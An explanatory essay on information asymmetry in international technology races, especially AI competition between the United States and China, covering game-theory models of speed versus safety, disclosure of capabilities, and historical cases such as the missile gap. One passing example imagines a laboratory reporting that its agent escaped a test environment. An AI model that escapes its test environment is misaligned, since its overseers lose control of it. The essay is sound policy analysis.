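# Information asymmetry and transparency in international technology races

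## What rivals in a technology race can and cannot see

A technology race is a competition between states, or between firms, to be first with a new technology that would give its owner a large advantage. The usual example is the wartime effort to build an atomic bomb before Germany did, and many analysts now describe American and Chinese work on artificial intelligence in the same terms. In an ordinary arms race, states build more of the weapons they already know how to make, and the main dangers are war and waste. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) points out that in a race for a new technology, the work itself is also dangerous, because an accident in development or at first use can harm every state, including the winner. Each competitor therefore has to divide its effort between speed and safety.

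How a state divides its effort between speed and safety depends partly on what it knows about its rival. If it learns that the gap between them is wide, both can ease off, since the leader has time to be careful and the follower has little to gain from rushing. But when the gap is narrow, each side can see that cutting safety slightly might decide the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues find both effects in their formal model. Sharing technical knowledge can also have mixed effects. It helps the follower catch up, which is why governments guard it, yet Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, describe a pact in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the follower, in return, stays out of one kind of technology.

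Some writers object to the word "race". Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, reserve it for a contest over something that only one side can enjoy and that neither side can restrict access to. They argue that AI meets neither condition, because a company can shut users out of its models and one country's use of an openly published model does not reduce another's. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, also deny that the contest with China is a race or that it is worth running. Most of the theory needs only a looser sense of the word, in which coming first brings an advantage and haste adds danger. Whether coming first in AI is as valuable as governments suppose is a separate and important question.

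### Four kinds of information

Information asymmetry is a situation in which one party knows something relevant that the other does not. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) repeats the standard example of a used car whose seller knows its condition when the buyer does not. The seller of a good car would gladly prove it is sound, but the buyer cannot take the seller's word because the seller of a bad car would say the same thing. As a result, a good car may go unsold. A government that really is being careful, or has stopped a dangerous project, has the same problem convincing its rivals.

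Ignorance that both sides share can help prevent a race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states deciding whether to race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. If both feel sure that it can be built and give catastrophe little enough weight, they tend to race, because the laggard becomes desperate and the frontrunner confident. Moderate doubt about whether it can be built widens the range of conditions in which a joint pause is rational, because neither side is certain that either could win.

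Rivals might learn four kinds of information about each other. Capability information shows how far along a rival is, without providing the means to copy its technology. Know-how helps a rival build the technology and includes algorithms, training methods, data and model weights (the numbers a model acquires in training and runs on). Safety information covers risks, tests, safeguards and incidents. Compliance information shows whether a party is keeping an agreement.

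*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017) divides openness in a similar way, treating openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals as separate policies with separate effects. Bostrom judged openness about safety measures and goals plausibly good. He worried that openness about code, science and possibly capability could make the competition so close that no one could win while using a safety method that took any extra time. The first three items on his list are know-how, but "goals" does not exactly match any of the four kinds, and the list does not include compliance.

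Real disclosures rarely carry just one kind.

| Disclosure | Capability | Know-how | Safety | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score (result on a standard test) | Yes, for the model tested | Very little | Only if the test measures a danger | Only if an agreement caps abilities |
| Published safety report | Often | If it explains methods in detail | Yes | If the developer had promised the tests |
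| Open weights (parameters anyone can download) | Yes | Yes, ready to use | Yes, since outsiders can run tests | Little |
| Count of chips in a data centre | Roughly | No | No | If an agreement limits computing power |
| Incident warning | Often | Usually little | Yes | If the incident broke an agreement |

A benchmark score describes the model that a firm chose to test and publish, and the firm may have a better one internally, so the score is a dated lower bound on what the firm has. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models AI competition in which a firm's internal progress becomes visible only when it deploys the result. A longer lag lets a firm build a bigger lead before its rival responds, and makes it more tempting to break an understanding to go slowly.

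A chip count indicates what a rival could do, but not how good its algorithms are or what the chips are being used for. It is, however, hard to hide. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a superintelligence project would need data-centre construction on a scale that other states could easily observe with their own surveillance, so confirming it would reveal nothing new. The same count becomes compliance information once two governments agree to a ceiling on computing power. Unlike the other three kinds of information, compliance information is defined by what the parties have promised.

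Safety reports mix different kinds of information the most. A laboratory might report that its model helped novices through a difficult step in growing a pathogen, explain how it trained a filter to block such help, and add that it ran the test before release, as it had promised. The finding about novices is both safety and capability information. The account of the filter is safety information that may also provide know-how, and the remark about timing is compliance information. The laboratory could omit the training details and keep the rest, but it could not report the danger without revealing the capability behind it. Incident warnings present the same difficulty, since a laboratory that tells others its agent escaped from a test environment also reveals that it has an agent able to escape.

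Releasing a model's weights reveals the most, because rivals can then run, adapt and study the model. But the release need not reveal the training data or the training process, and a rival who can use the model may still be unable to build its successor.

### What keeps information at home

Information is a strategic asset, as *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* puts it, so anyone with an informational advantage has a reason to protect it. Several barriers protect such advantages.

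State secrecy covers governments' own use of AI. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (2026) notes that states have strategic reasons to conceal the tasks, data, models and evaluation standards of the AI they use in diplomacy, intelligence and security. Firms have trade secrets, which currently include the unreleased models behind the deployment lag. Limits on publication are harder to see, because an unpublished paper leaves no trace. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) observes that AI research went from very open to much more secretive within a few years, and that anyone relying on public information probably has a flawed picture. Its exercises also suggest that secrets can be hard to keep, since theft of weights or algorithmic secrets was among the most common events in every game. This is evidence of what informed players expect and does not measure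 how often such theft happens.

A developer can also sell a model while refusing some customers. According to Babic and Wong, OpenAI excludes users in China from its GPT models, while the Chinese company DeepSeek publishes models that anyone can run. Finally, governments control which goods and people may cross their borders. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could export its H200 processors to China, with a 25 per cent fee on every sale, while broader American restrictions on advanced chips remained in dispute. Chip controls mostly limit what a rival can build. Researchers carry know-how in their heads, so controls on their travel limit what a rival can learn.

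These barriers hide more than they are meant to. A government that classifies a project to protect its algorithms also hides the project's accident record, and a firm that withholds a model from foreign users also withholds it from foreign safety testers. Competition increases the secrecy. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing makes it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on essential safety research and for the public to debate the risks.

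### Two games

Most discussion of AI rivalry stems from the fear of a race to the bottom, in which each side cuts safety because it expects the other to gain by doing so. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) classes this as a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off cooperating but each believes that defecting is in its own interest. Companies then provide less safety than society wants and less than they themselves would prefer. They may not even gain ground, because when one firm trims its testing and the others match it, they end up in much the same relative positions as before, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) observes. A regulator can sometimes stop this within a country, but there is no regulator to stop it between states.

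People behave this way in the laboratory. In the experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development according to what their opponent had just done and where they stood in the race, and those who were behind leaned towards unsafe development. An idealised game is very different from government decision-making, but the experiment suggests that safety depends on what each side sees of the other, and two simple games show when we should expect this.

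In the prisoner's dilemma, a prosecutor questions two suspects separately. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do better if both stay silent than if both confess. In the stag hunt, a fable from Rousseau, two hunters must work together to catch a stag, but either can catch a hare alone. The stag hunt can also describe two states, A and B, each choosing whether to develop a technology carefully or to hurry. The numbers are payoffs, with A's first, and higher is better.

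Stag hunt:

| | B is careful | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A hurries | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Prisoner's dilemma:

| | B is careful | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| A hurries | 5, 0 | 3, 3 |

The stag hunt payoffs come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997, last revised October 2025). The second table differs only in the reward for hurrying while the other side is careful, which rises from 3 to 5.

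Let q be the probability A assigns to B being careful. In the stag hunt, care brings A an expected 4q and haste brings 3 whatever B does, so A should be careful when q is above three quarters. Good evidence about B can therefore change A's best choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, care still brings 4q, but haste brings 5q + 3(1 − q), or 3 + 2q, which is larger for every possible q. A would hurry even if it knew exactly what B would do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that A needs to know only its own payoffs.

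In the stag hunt, ignorance does harm even when nobody intends it. If A thinks B is equally likely to be careful or to hurry, A's expected payoff is 2 from care and 3 from haste, so A hurries and the better outcome is lost. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the classic application of both games to states, adds that suspicion spreads. A hunter who voices doubts about his companions makes them doubt him, which gives them a reason to go after the hare.

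Analysts disagree about which table describes AI, and much of the disagreement concerns that one altered number. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) expresses it as a formula. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military importance. A now stands for the value of building AGI first, B for the value of coming second, x for a careful country's chance of beating a hurrying one, and c for the harm both countries bear from the extra risk if either hurries. Against a careful rival, hurrying raises a country's chance of being first from one half to 1 − x, a gain worth (0.5 − x)(A − B). The race is a prisoner's dilemma if that gain exceeds c, but if the gain is smaller than c, mutual care is also stable, as in the stag hunt. With x at 0.3 and A − B at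 100, the switch comes when c is 20.

*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, finds a similar switch by weighing victory against human extinction or permanent loss of control. A 10 per cent chance of that catastrophe is enough to make the race a stag hunt if the catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, but the chance has to reach 50 per cent if the two are equal in size. Katzke and Futerman also argue that the race is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 for joint restraint, 1 for a joint race, 2 for racing alone and 0 for holding back alone. With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than about 11 per cent likely to do the same, compared with 75 per cent for the hunters. None of these figures is an estimate, but they show how much a state's need for information about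 its rival depends on how bad it thinks the race is.

On the other side, Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, begins with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China sabotage each other, although cooperation would bring the most growth. He finds conditions for cooperation only after adding the accumulating risks of misuse, misalignment and proliferation, which brings him closer to his opponents than his starting point suggests. An analyst can also create a dilemma by leaving out a possible outcome. Jervis cites a 1903 British army memorandum on railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan that considered what would follow if Britain built one, if Russia did, or if both did, but not if neither did.

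In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, information about what a rival is doing cannot change a government's choice, but information about how dangerous the technology is can change the payoffs and so turn the race into a different game. For that to slow the race, both governments must see the danger, and each must know that the other sees it. If one government thinks the risk is small and would hurry regardless, a rival that knows this does best to hurry too, even if it is alarmed.

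Repetition also eases the dilemma. Jervis notes that when the same states face the same choice repeatedly, with no known end, the prisoner's dilemma comes to resemble the stag hunt, because a state that cheats now can lose cooperation later. Information about the rival's conduct then matters because, as Abraham and colleagues observe, a threat to punish acceleration works only if a country can detect the acceleration.

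## How knowledge of a rival's capability changes the risks each side takes

A government can't directly infer how careful a rival will be from how far along it is, but the two are connected because a state with a long lead has time for precautions that a state with a short lead does not. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built a small mathematical model of this reasoning in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013; journal version 2016). They were surprised to find that disaster became more likely as competitors learned more about each other's capabilities, and even about their own. Emery-Xu and colleagues later added luck to the model and concluded that the danger of openness depends on how much luck is involved.

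### The model

Two states compete to build a technology. Each has a capability x, which stands for whatever determines its speed if it takes no precautions, such as money, researchers and existing knowledge. Each state's x is independent and equally likely to be any value from 0 to μ. Each state then chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit, so a state's performance in the race is x − s.

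The winner uses the technology, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that ruins both sides. A state gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − η if its rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where η measures enmity. At η = 0 a state does not care who wins, and at η = 1 it regards its rival's safe victory as no better than a disaster.

Abandoning every precaution adds exactly 1 to a state's performance, and how much that matters depends on μ. If μ is 0.5, the gain exceeds the largest possible lead, so recklessness decides the race. If μ is 10, recklessness seldom changes the result.

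In the original model the state with the higher performance always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues replace this rule with a logistic contest function, which turns a lead in performance, d, into a chance of winning:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + e^(−m·d))

Here m is decisiveness, or how strongly a small lead raises the chance of winning. At m = 0, both sides are equally likely to win, whatever the lead. A lead of 0.1 gives a 62 per cent chance of winning at m = 5 and 88 per cent at m = 20. As m grows without limit, the leader becomes certain to win, as in the original. An earlier draft, Emery, Park and Trager (2022), *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, suggests what this could mean for AI. An existing lead probably has a large effect on who wins if progress comes from running known algorithms on more computing power, and a smaller effect if researchers do not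 know which algorithms will work.

With P as its chance of winning, a state's expected payoff is

s·P + (1 − η)·(rival's s)·(1 − P)

Both papers look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices that neither state would want to change on its own.

### How much safety each state chooses

The algebra is simplest at unlimited decisiveness.

Suppose that neither state knows even its own capability. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to this position when they wrote, because organisations knew their own resources but not how hard the problem was. Both states then choose the same safety level s, and each wins half the time. If one state reduces its safety by a small amount ε, it adds ε to the risk of disaster in the half of cases where it wins, an expected loss of ε/2. It also raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth ηs. The expected loss and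 gain are equal at s = μ/(2η).

Now suppose each state knows its own capability but not its rival's. A state with capability x wins if its rival is less capable, which has probability x/μ, so cutting safety by ε lowers its expected payoff by ε·x/μ. The cut also lets it beat some rivals that are slightly more capable. How many depends on how quickly performance rises with capability, which is 1 − s′, where s′ is the slope of the rule linking safety to capability. The chance of winning therefore rises by ε/(μ(1 − s′)), and each unit of that chance is again worth ηs. Balancing the loss and the gain gives x(1 − s′) = ηs, which the straight line s = x/(1 + η) solves. Under this rule, weaker states take more risk, whatever their rival's actual capability.

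If both capabilities are public, only the gap between them, Δ, matters. The laggard can overtake a leader whose safety is s by dropping its own safety to just below s − Δ, for a payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − η)s. It prefers to stay behind if s is at most Δ/η, so the leader chooses s = Δ/η, the highest safety at which the laggard won't try to overtake it. The laggard chooses (1 − η)Δ/η, so it would win if the leader became any more careful.

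Each rule caps safety at 1, its maximum. The risk of disaster is one minus the winner's average safety across all possible random draws of capability. The table shows the results for η = 0.9, calculated from the model's formulas.

| What the states know | Safety, up to a maximum of 1 | Disaster risk, μ = 1 | Disaster risk, μ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither capability | μ/(2η) | 0.44 | 0 |
| Own capability only | x/(1 + η) | 0.65 | 0.13 |
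| Both capabilities | Δ/η for the leader | 0.63 | 0.27 |

In the first row, both states choose a safety level of 1/1.8, or 0.56, when μ is 1, so the risk is 1 − 0.56, or 0.44. With private information, the winner holds the higher of two capability draws, and averaging over those draws gives a risk of 1 − 2μ/(3(1 + η)) while μ is below 1 + η, and (1 + η)²/(3μ²) above that. With public information, small capability gaps are more likely than large ones, and the average risk is η/μ − η²/(3μ²) when μ is at least η. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) writes the public-information formula differently but gets the same values, 0.63 and 0.27.

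The original model allows any number of teams. With five teams instead of two and μ = 3, the three risks rise to 0.33, 0.46 and 0.51. Adding teams always increases the danger when capabilities are unknown or public, but can reduce it when capabilities are private and μ is high enough, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

### Wide gaps and narrow gaps

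Disclosure can raise or lower the risk a leader takes, as two examples from the μ = 3 race show. In the first, the two sides have capabilities of 2 and 1.5. Under secrecy the leader knows it is strong, chooses full safety and wins, so the risk is zero. If both sides learn that the gap is only 0.5, the leader has to cut its safety to 0.56, and the risk rises to 0.44. In the second example, the capabilities are 1.2 and 0.2. Under secrecy the leader knows only that it is fairly weak, so it chooses a safety level of 0.63 and runs a risk of 0.37. Once it learns that its rival is a full point behind, it can choose full safety.

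Disclosure therefore removes the danger from lopsided races and creates it in close ones, so its average effect depends on how often each kind occurs. Under secrecy, a race is dangerous only if both states are weak, because a strong state would take care and still win. The chance of drawing two weak states falls as 1/μ². Under openness, two states of similar strength are enough to make a race dangerous, and the chance of that falls as 1/μ. At μ = 10, the risk is about 0.01 under secrecy and about 0.09 under openness.

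At low μ the order reverses, even at unlimited decisiveness. The difference is small in the table's example, 0.63 against 0.65, but it grows as enmity falls. With η and μ both at 0.5, the risk is 0.67 with public information and 0.78 with private information. Armstrong and colleagues also noticed this, and suggested encouraging teams to share more when capability matters little and enmity is low, and to keep their knowledge private otherwise.

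The published threshold between the two regimes appears to contain a misprint. Emery-Xu and colleagues state that, at unlimited decisiveness, public information is riskier than private information when μ exceeds ((η + 1)³ + η²)/(3η). The cube appears in the 2022 draft, the 2023 manuscript and the journal version, but setting the two risk formulas equal gives a square instead. For example, at η = 0.9 the printed threshold is 2.84, so private information should be riskier at μ = 2, but the formulas give a private risk of 0.30 and a public risk of 0.38. Even the corrected expression holds only for enmity (η) up to about 0.62. Above that, the two risks become equal in a range where the private risk follows a different formula, and at η = 0.9 this happens at μ of about 1.44.

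### When luck matters

Cutting corners helps less in a race that luck may decide. Emery-Xu and colleagues use "decisiveness", m, to describe how little luck affects the outcome. They prove that when capabilities are unknown or private, risk always rises with decisiveness unless risk is already zero. When capabilities are public, they prove only that risk is higher when decisiveness is unlimited than when it is near zero. In their simulations of this case, risk rises steeply with decisiveness, then falls slightly once m passes about 20.

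The general formulas use a function F, the cumulative distribution of a state's capability after adding the luck that separates it from its rival. If neither capability is known, safety is μ/(2η[F(μ) − F(0)]). The bracketed term equals 1 at unlimited decisiveness and shrinks as luck grows, which raises safety. At μ = 1 and η = 0.9, lowering decisiveness, m, from infinity to 5 reduces the risk from 0.44 to 0.23. For private information, the paper gives safety as the integral of F(c)^η over all c up to x, divided by F(x)^η. This reduces to x/(1 + η) at unlimited decisiveness.

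There is no general formula for public information, but the payoffs give a solution for a tie. Each state chooses a safety level of 2/(mη), up to a maximum of 1, where m is decisiveness. Two equal rivals with η = 0.9 take no precautions when decisiveness is unlimited, choose 0.44 at m = 5, and choose complete safety when m is below about 2.2. More luck therefore makes equal rivals safer, but it reduces safety when the gap is wide. With a gap of 0.9 and no luck, the leader is perfectly safe and always wins. At m = 5 the leader is still almost perfectly safe, but the laggard chooses only 0.35 and wins about one time in five.

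In the paper's central figure, which sets μ at 1.44 and η at 0.9, public information is riskier than private information only when m is above 6. Below that, private information is riskier, until both risks vanish near m = 0. The 2022 draft explains that a state that cannot see its rival's capability never learns that one of them effectively has no chance of winning, so it keeps taking risks even when luck makes them less worthwhile. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, doubt about whether superintelligence can be built has much the same effect as low decisiveness.

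The figure's value of μ happens to be at the crossing point calculated above, so its two curves converge again at a risk of about 0.495 as m grows without limit. High decisiveness therefore makes openness the more dangerous condition only if capability also matters enough relative to corner-cutting.

The other end of the figure is open to more serious doubt. If μ falls to zero, both states have the same capability and know it, so all three scenarios should produce the same behaviour. The no-information formula and the tie condition both give 2/(mη), but with η = 1 the private-information formula gives about 1.39/m instead of 2/m. This makes states look more reckless than their payoffs imply. With m = 5 and the figure's μ and η, solving the private case numerically from those payoffs gives a risk of about 0.30, compared with about 0.40 from the published formula and about 0.39 under public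 information. With m = 3, the same calculation gives about 0.12 for private information and 0.18 for public.

On these numbers, secrecy about capabilities remains safer than openness at moderate decisiveness, and the reversal at m = 6 comes from the formula. The calculation is coarse and covers only two points, so it does not rule out a reversal at other values of μ and η. But a government should not rely on the reversal to argue that openness about capabilities becomes safe once luck plays a large part. Neither the effects of wide and narrow gaps nor the advantage of openness at low μ depends on the disputed formula.

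According to both papers, ignorance of one's own capability is never riskier than private knowledge of it. According to the 2022 draft, it is never riskier than public knowledge either. A state that does not know its own capability has an even chance of being ahead, so it has less reason to gamble than a state that knows it is weak. This finding is hard to use as policy because governments and laboratories want to know how good their own systems are, and they can hardly manage a dangerous technology without finding out.

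### What the models leave out

In the basic model, overall safety depends only on the winner's precautions, and a disaster hurts every state equally. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax the first assumption by letting safety depend partly on the loser, as it would if both sides ran hazardous tests along the way. This raises the risk, because each state's caution slows it as much as before but now provides only part of the overall safety. In the no-information race with μ = 1 and η = 0.9, giving winner and loser equal weight cuts each state's safety from 0.56 to 0.31 and raises the risk from 0.44 to 0.69. Emery-Xu and colleagues also let states differ in how much they mind a disaster. A state that minds a great deal still cuts its precautions when it faces one that minds less.

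The paper assumes that capabilities are fixed in advance because races are too short for budgets to grow much. This simplifies the algebra, but a government that discovers it is slightly behind can also spend more. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner in expectation, but it raises the danger on one side of a critical market size and lowers it on the other. Past that size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. In such a setting, news of a narrow gap could change budgets as well as caution, so it would have no single predictable effect. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, capability grows during the race, and two firms choose their speed of development again at each date.

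The model also assumes that information is free and accurate, so nobody chooses whether to disclose and nobody can lie. With hindsight, the leader in the 2 and 1.5 pair would have preferred secrecy, because openness cuts its expected payoff from 1 to 0.56. The leader in the 1.2 and 0.2 pair would have preferred full disclosure, which raises its payoff from 0.63 to 1. Voluntary disclosures are therefore likely to come from states that expect to intimidate a distant follower, and a state that is not far ahead has a reason to pretend that it is. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and leave voluntary disclosure and spying to future work.

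Finally, learning a rival's capability does not improve one's own, but in practice a demonstration convincing enough to prove a lead may also show the rival how to close it. If a disclosure reveals enough know-how to narrow the gap from 0.9 to 0.5, the leader's safety at unlimited decisiveness falls from 1 to 0.56, in addition to any effect of the announcement itself. The leader need not lose by sharing know-how if it gets restraint in return, as in the pact that Stafford and Trager propose. Whether such a pact can hold when the prize for being first is large depends on the size of the gap.

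### Laggards who are close enough to gamble

At unlimited decisiveness, a race in which both sides know each other's capabilities is most dangerous when they are tied, and any widening of the capability gap reduces the danger. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find that a tie can instead be safer than a race with a clear leader. Both states always know their relative positions exactly in this model too, so secrecy does not explain the disagreement.

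Each state in the race has one of three levels of knowledge and, in every period, some chance of rising to the next. It can wait, or it can deploy a version of the technology at or below its current level. The newest version it can build is the most likely both to win and to cause a disaster, while an older version is weaker but better understood. At the top level, however, the technology is safe and certain to work, so a state benefits from waiting if its rival waits too. A disaster lowers each side's payoff by 1, and losing lowers it by e, the level of enmity on a scale from 0 to 1.

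If two states are tied at the middle level and both wait, each has an even chance of losing, so its expected loss is e/2, where e is the level of enmity. One of them could instead deploy the older version, with a risk δ of disaster and a probability p that the attempt ends the race, in victory or disaster. Deploying is the better choice when p·e/2 is greater than δ. With δ at 1 per cent and p at 13 per cent, tied states wait only if enmity is below about 0.15.

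A laggard one level behind its rival has no older version to fall back on. The weapon its rival could deploy cautiously is the laggard's newest and least understood. If enmity is moderate, or if that weapon would probably fail, the laggard waits, and the danger rises only when it catches up. If enmity is high and the weapon has a reasonable chance of working, the laggard deploys it immediately despite the risk. In that case, catching up reduces the danger, because the laggard can then achieve the same performance more safely. The leader may respond to the laggard's risk-taking by deploying sooner itself, to end the race before its rival causes a disaster.

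The two accounts differ mainly in the laggard's chance of winning. At unlimited decisiveness, the laggard in the Armstrong model never wins because the leader always goes just fast enough to stay ahead, so the laggard's recklessness has no effect. It does have an effect when luck also influences who wins. In the m = 5 race described above, two tied states each choose a safety of 0.44, but a laggard half a point behind chooses 0.36. Overall risk still falls in that example, since the leader becomes more careful and wins more often. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, the laggard gets a new chance to win in every period, and its lower level of knowledge is itself a source of danger. With enough enmity, overall risk rises instead.

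Their proof covers cases where the older version carries little risk and the newest an intermediate amount, and where knowledge advances either slowly or quickly enough. They compare only the least dangerous equilibria, so real states might do worse. The pattern also holds when there are more than two racers, and when a disaster harms only the state that causes it.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* offers a little behavioural evidence that a frustrated laggard takes more risks. Its 338 participants could move 1 step a round safely or 1.5 steps unsafely, and they were more likely to choose the unsafe option when they were behind. However, this analysis was exploratory, done after the preregistered hypotheses had failed. In the full statistical model, the effect of position was only just significant, and it lost significance when the researchers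 left out each player's opening move. The risk also fell only on the player who took it. The evidence that players tended to copy an opponent's unsafe choice was statistically stronger.

Lowering enmity does not raise the risk in any of the models. Bova and colleagues examine one way to lower it among firms, a pledge by the eventual winner to give part of its profits to good causes. If each firm pledges half and regards the donated money as 40 per cent as bad as a disaster, an enmity of 0.9 has the same effect as one of 0.56, and the risk in the public race with μ = 1 falls from 0.63 to 0.46. They also find that firms seldom want to withdraw from such a pledge after learning one another's capabilities. Rival governments have no obvious equivalent to donated profits, although a credible promise to share the benefits would work in the same way.

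Stafford and colleagues show that making the newest version of a technology safer can increase the overall danger, because states that had held back now deploy it. In one of their examples with low enmity (e = 0.3), both sides deploy their newest versions at every stage if each attempt carries less than about a 17 per cent risk of disaster. Between 17 and 20 per cent the laggard holds back, and above 20 per cent the leader waits as well. Lowering the risk from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore start a race between two sides that had been waiting, whereas a larger improvement could still leave everyone better off. When enmity is high, states may already be deploying whatever they have, in which case even a small improvement helps.

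Stafford and colleagues conclude that if great powers can no longer keep secrets, they could take fewer risks or more. Two bitter rivals with the same level of knowledge may take fewer risks than they would if one trailed. But openness can also strengthen a laggard that was too weak to bother taking risks, so that it now has reason to try. A leader that expects openness to erode its advantage has a reason to use it early.

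## Races driven by mistaken estimates of the rival

In the models described so far, a state may not know its rival's strength, but nobody can deceive it. Real governments have been badly wrong about their rivals. During the Second World War, the United States hurried to beat a German atomic bomb programme that was making little progress, and in the late 1950s it rushed to close a missile gap with the Soviet Union that was in fact in its own favour. If such mistakes drive races, accurate information should slow them down, but the historical cases only partly support this idea.

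### Why states misjudge each other

War is costly, so two rational states should usually be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, identifies essentially two obstacles to such a settlement. States have private information about their capabilities and resolve, along with reasons to misrepresent it, and they cannot always commit to honouring a bargain later.

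Private information can block a deal that would benefit both sides. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, and the stronger has an 80 per cent chance of winning a war in which each side would lose 10 whoever won. Fighting is then worth 70 to the stronger state and 10 to the weaker, so both would do better with any split that gives the stronger state between 70 and 90. But if the weaker state thinks the odds are even, it expects 40 from fighting and will concede no more than 60, which is less than the stronger state expects from war. The stronger state cannot resolve this just by stating its true odds, because a state with worse odds would have reason to make the same claim.

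A state may also prefer to look weaker than it is, or to reveal nothing. Emery-Xu and colleagues review earlier models of this choice. In Kydd (2000), states arm in private when others regard them as weak, so that they can get better terms later. Meirowitz and Sartori (2008) find that states keep their capabilities private for the same reason, even when this makes war more likely. A rival that reveals nothing may therefore be either weak or strong.

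Fear leads states to misjudge their rivals even when nobody is bluffing. Jervis describes a security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* explains how this leads to Jervis's "spiral model", in which states that want only security end up competing. Kydd's *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (1997) treats the spiral as a problem of inference, since a state that sees its rival arm has to judge whether a peaceful rival would have done the same.

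Suppose A thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that B is aggressive, and that an aggressive B would certainly arm. If A understands that a peaceful B might be frightened enough to arm half the time, seeing B arm raises A's estimate to 33 per cent. If A instead believes that peaceful states have no reason to fear it, and puts the chance of a peaceful B arming at 10 per cent, seeing B arm raises the estimate to 71 per cent. In the second case, A overestimates the chance that B is aggressive because it underestimates how threatening it looks to B. According to Jervis, the security dilemma eases when defence has the advantage and when defensive preparations look different from offensive ones. The second condition is hard to meet with AI, because a data centre looks much the same whatever its owner intends.

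Governments also prepare for stronger rivals than they think they probably face. If underestimating a rival would do ten times as much harm as overestimating it, preparing for the worst makes sense whenever the chance that the rival is ahead exceeds 1 in 11. Intelligence officers with little evidence can seldom show that the chance is lower than that. Worst-case planning can be sensible for each side and still intensify a race, because each side sees the other's preparations but not the doubts behind them.

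### Overestimated rivals

Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in 1938, and physicists who had fled Germany feared that it would build the first bomb. Nobody yet knew how hard building one would be. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, estimates in 1939 and 1940 of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast when it would finish, and by 1944 the Manhattan Project was using 0.4 per cent of American GDP. The physicist Edward Teller worried that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that this was very unlikely, but some unease remained at the time of the first test in July 1945.

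Germany was not close to building an atomic bomb, and in 1942 its army concluded that it could not finish one in time to affect the war. Albert Einstein, who had signed the 1939 letter warning President Roosevelt about a German bomb, told *Newsweek* in 1947 that he would have done nothing had he known that Germany would fail. His statement is good evidence that a mistaken estimate helped to start the American project, but the mistake does not explain why the project continued. In November 1944 American investigators captured papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near having a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos when he learned that the Germans had given up, but almost nobody else did. Work continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first bomb test.

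The American atomic bomb project shows how hard it is to keep a race secret. American physicists began withholding their results on fission around 1940. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that the subject had vanished from Western journals, inferred that the Americans were building a weapon, and wrote to Stalin urging a Soviet programme.

In the missile gap, the Soviet Union encouraged the United States to overestimate Soviet strength. Emery-Xu and colleagues recount that in October 1957 Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". He hoped that the United States would think it was too far behind to compete and accept Soviet demands. The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959, but the Americans responded by building faster. When they learned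 the truth in 1961, they had about 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

Bluffing did not discourage a rival that had the means to catch up, but the false estimate explains less of the build-up than it seems to. By Emery-Xu and colleagues' figures, the United States went from 40 missiles in 1961 to more than 1,000 by 1965, so it added over 95 per cent of them after it knew it was ahead. Some of those missiles came from programmes that the scare had started, and others from rivalry between the armed services and a wish for clear superiority. The Air Force, which gave higher estimates than other agencies, also stood to receive the missiles.

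Correcting the mistaken estimate also carried risks. In October 1961 the Pentagon announced that the United States had the larger nuclear force. This exposed the Soviet Union's bluff, and the following year it moved shorter-range missiles to Cuba. Historians disagree about how much the exposed weakness motivated that decision, but most think it played some part.

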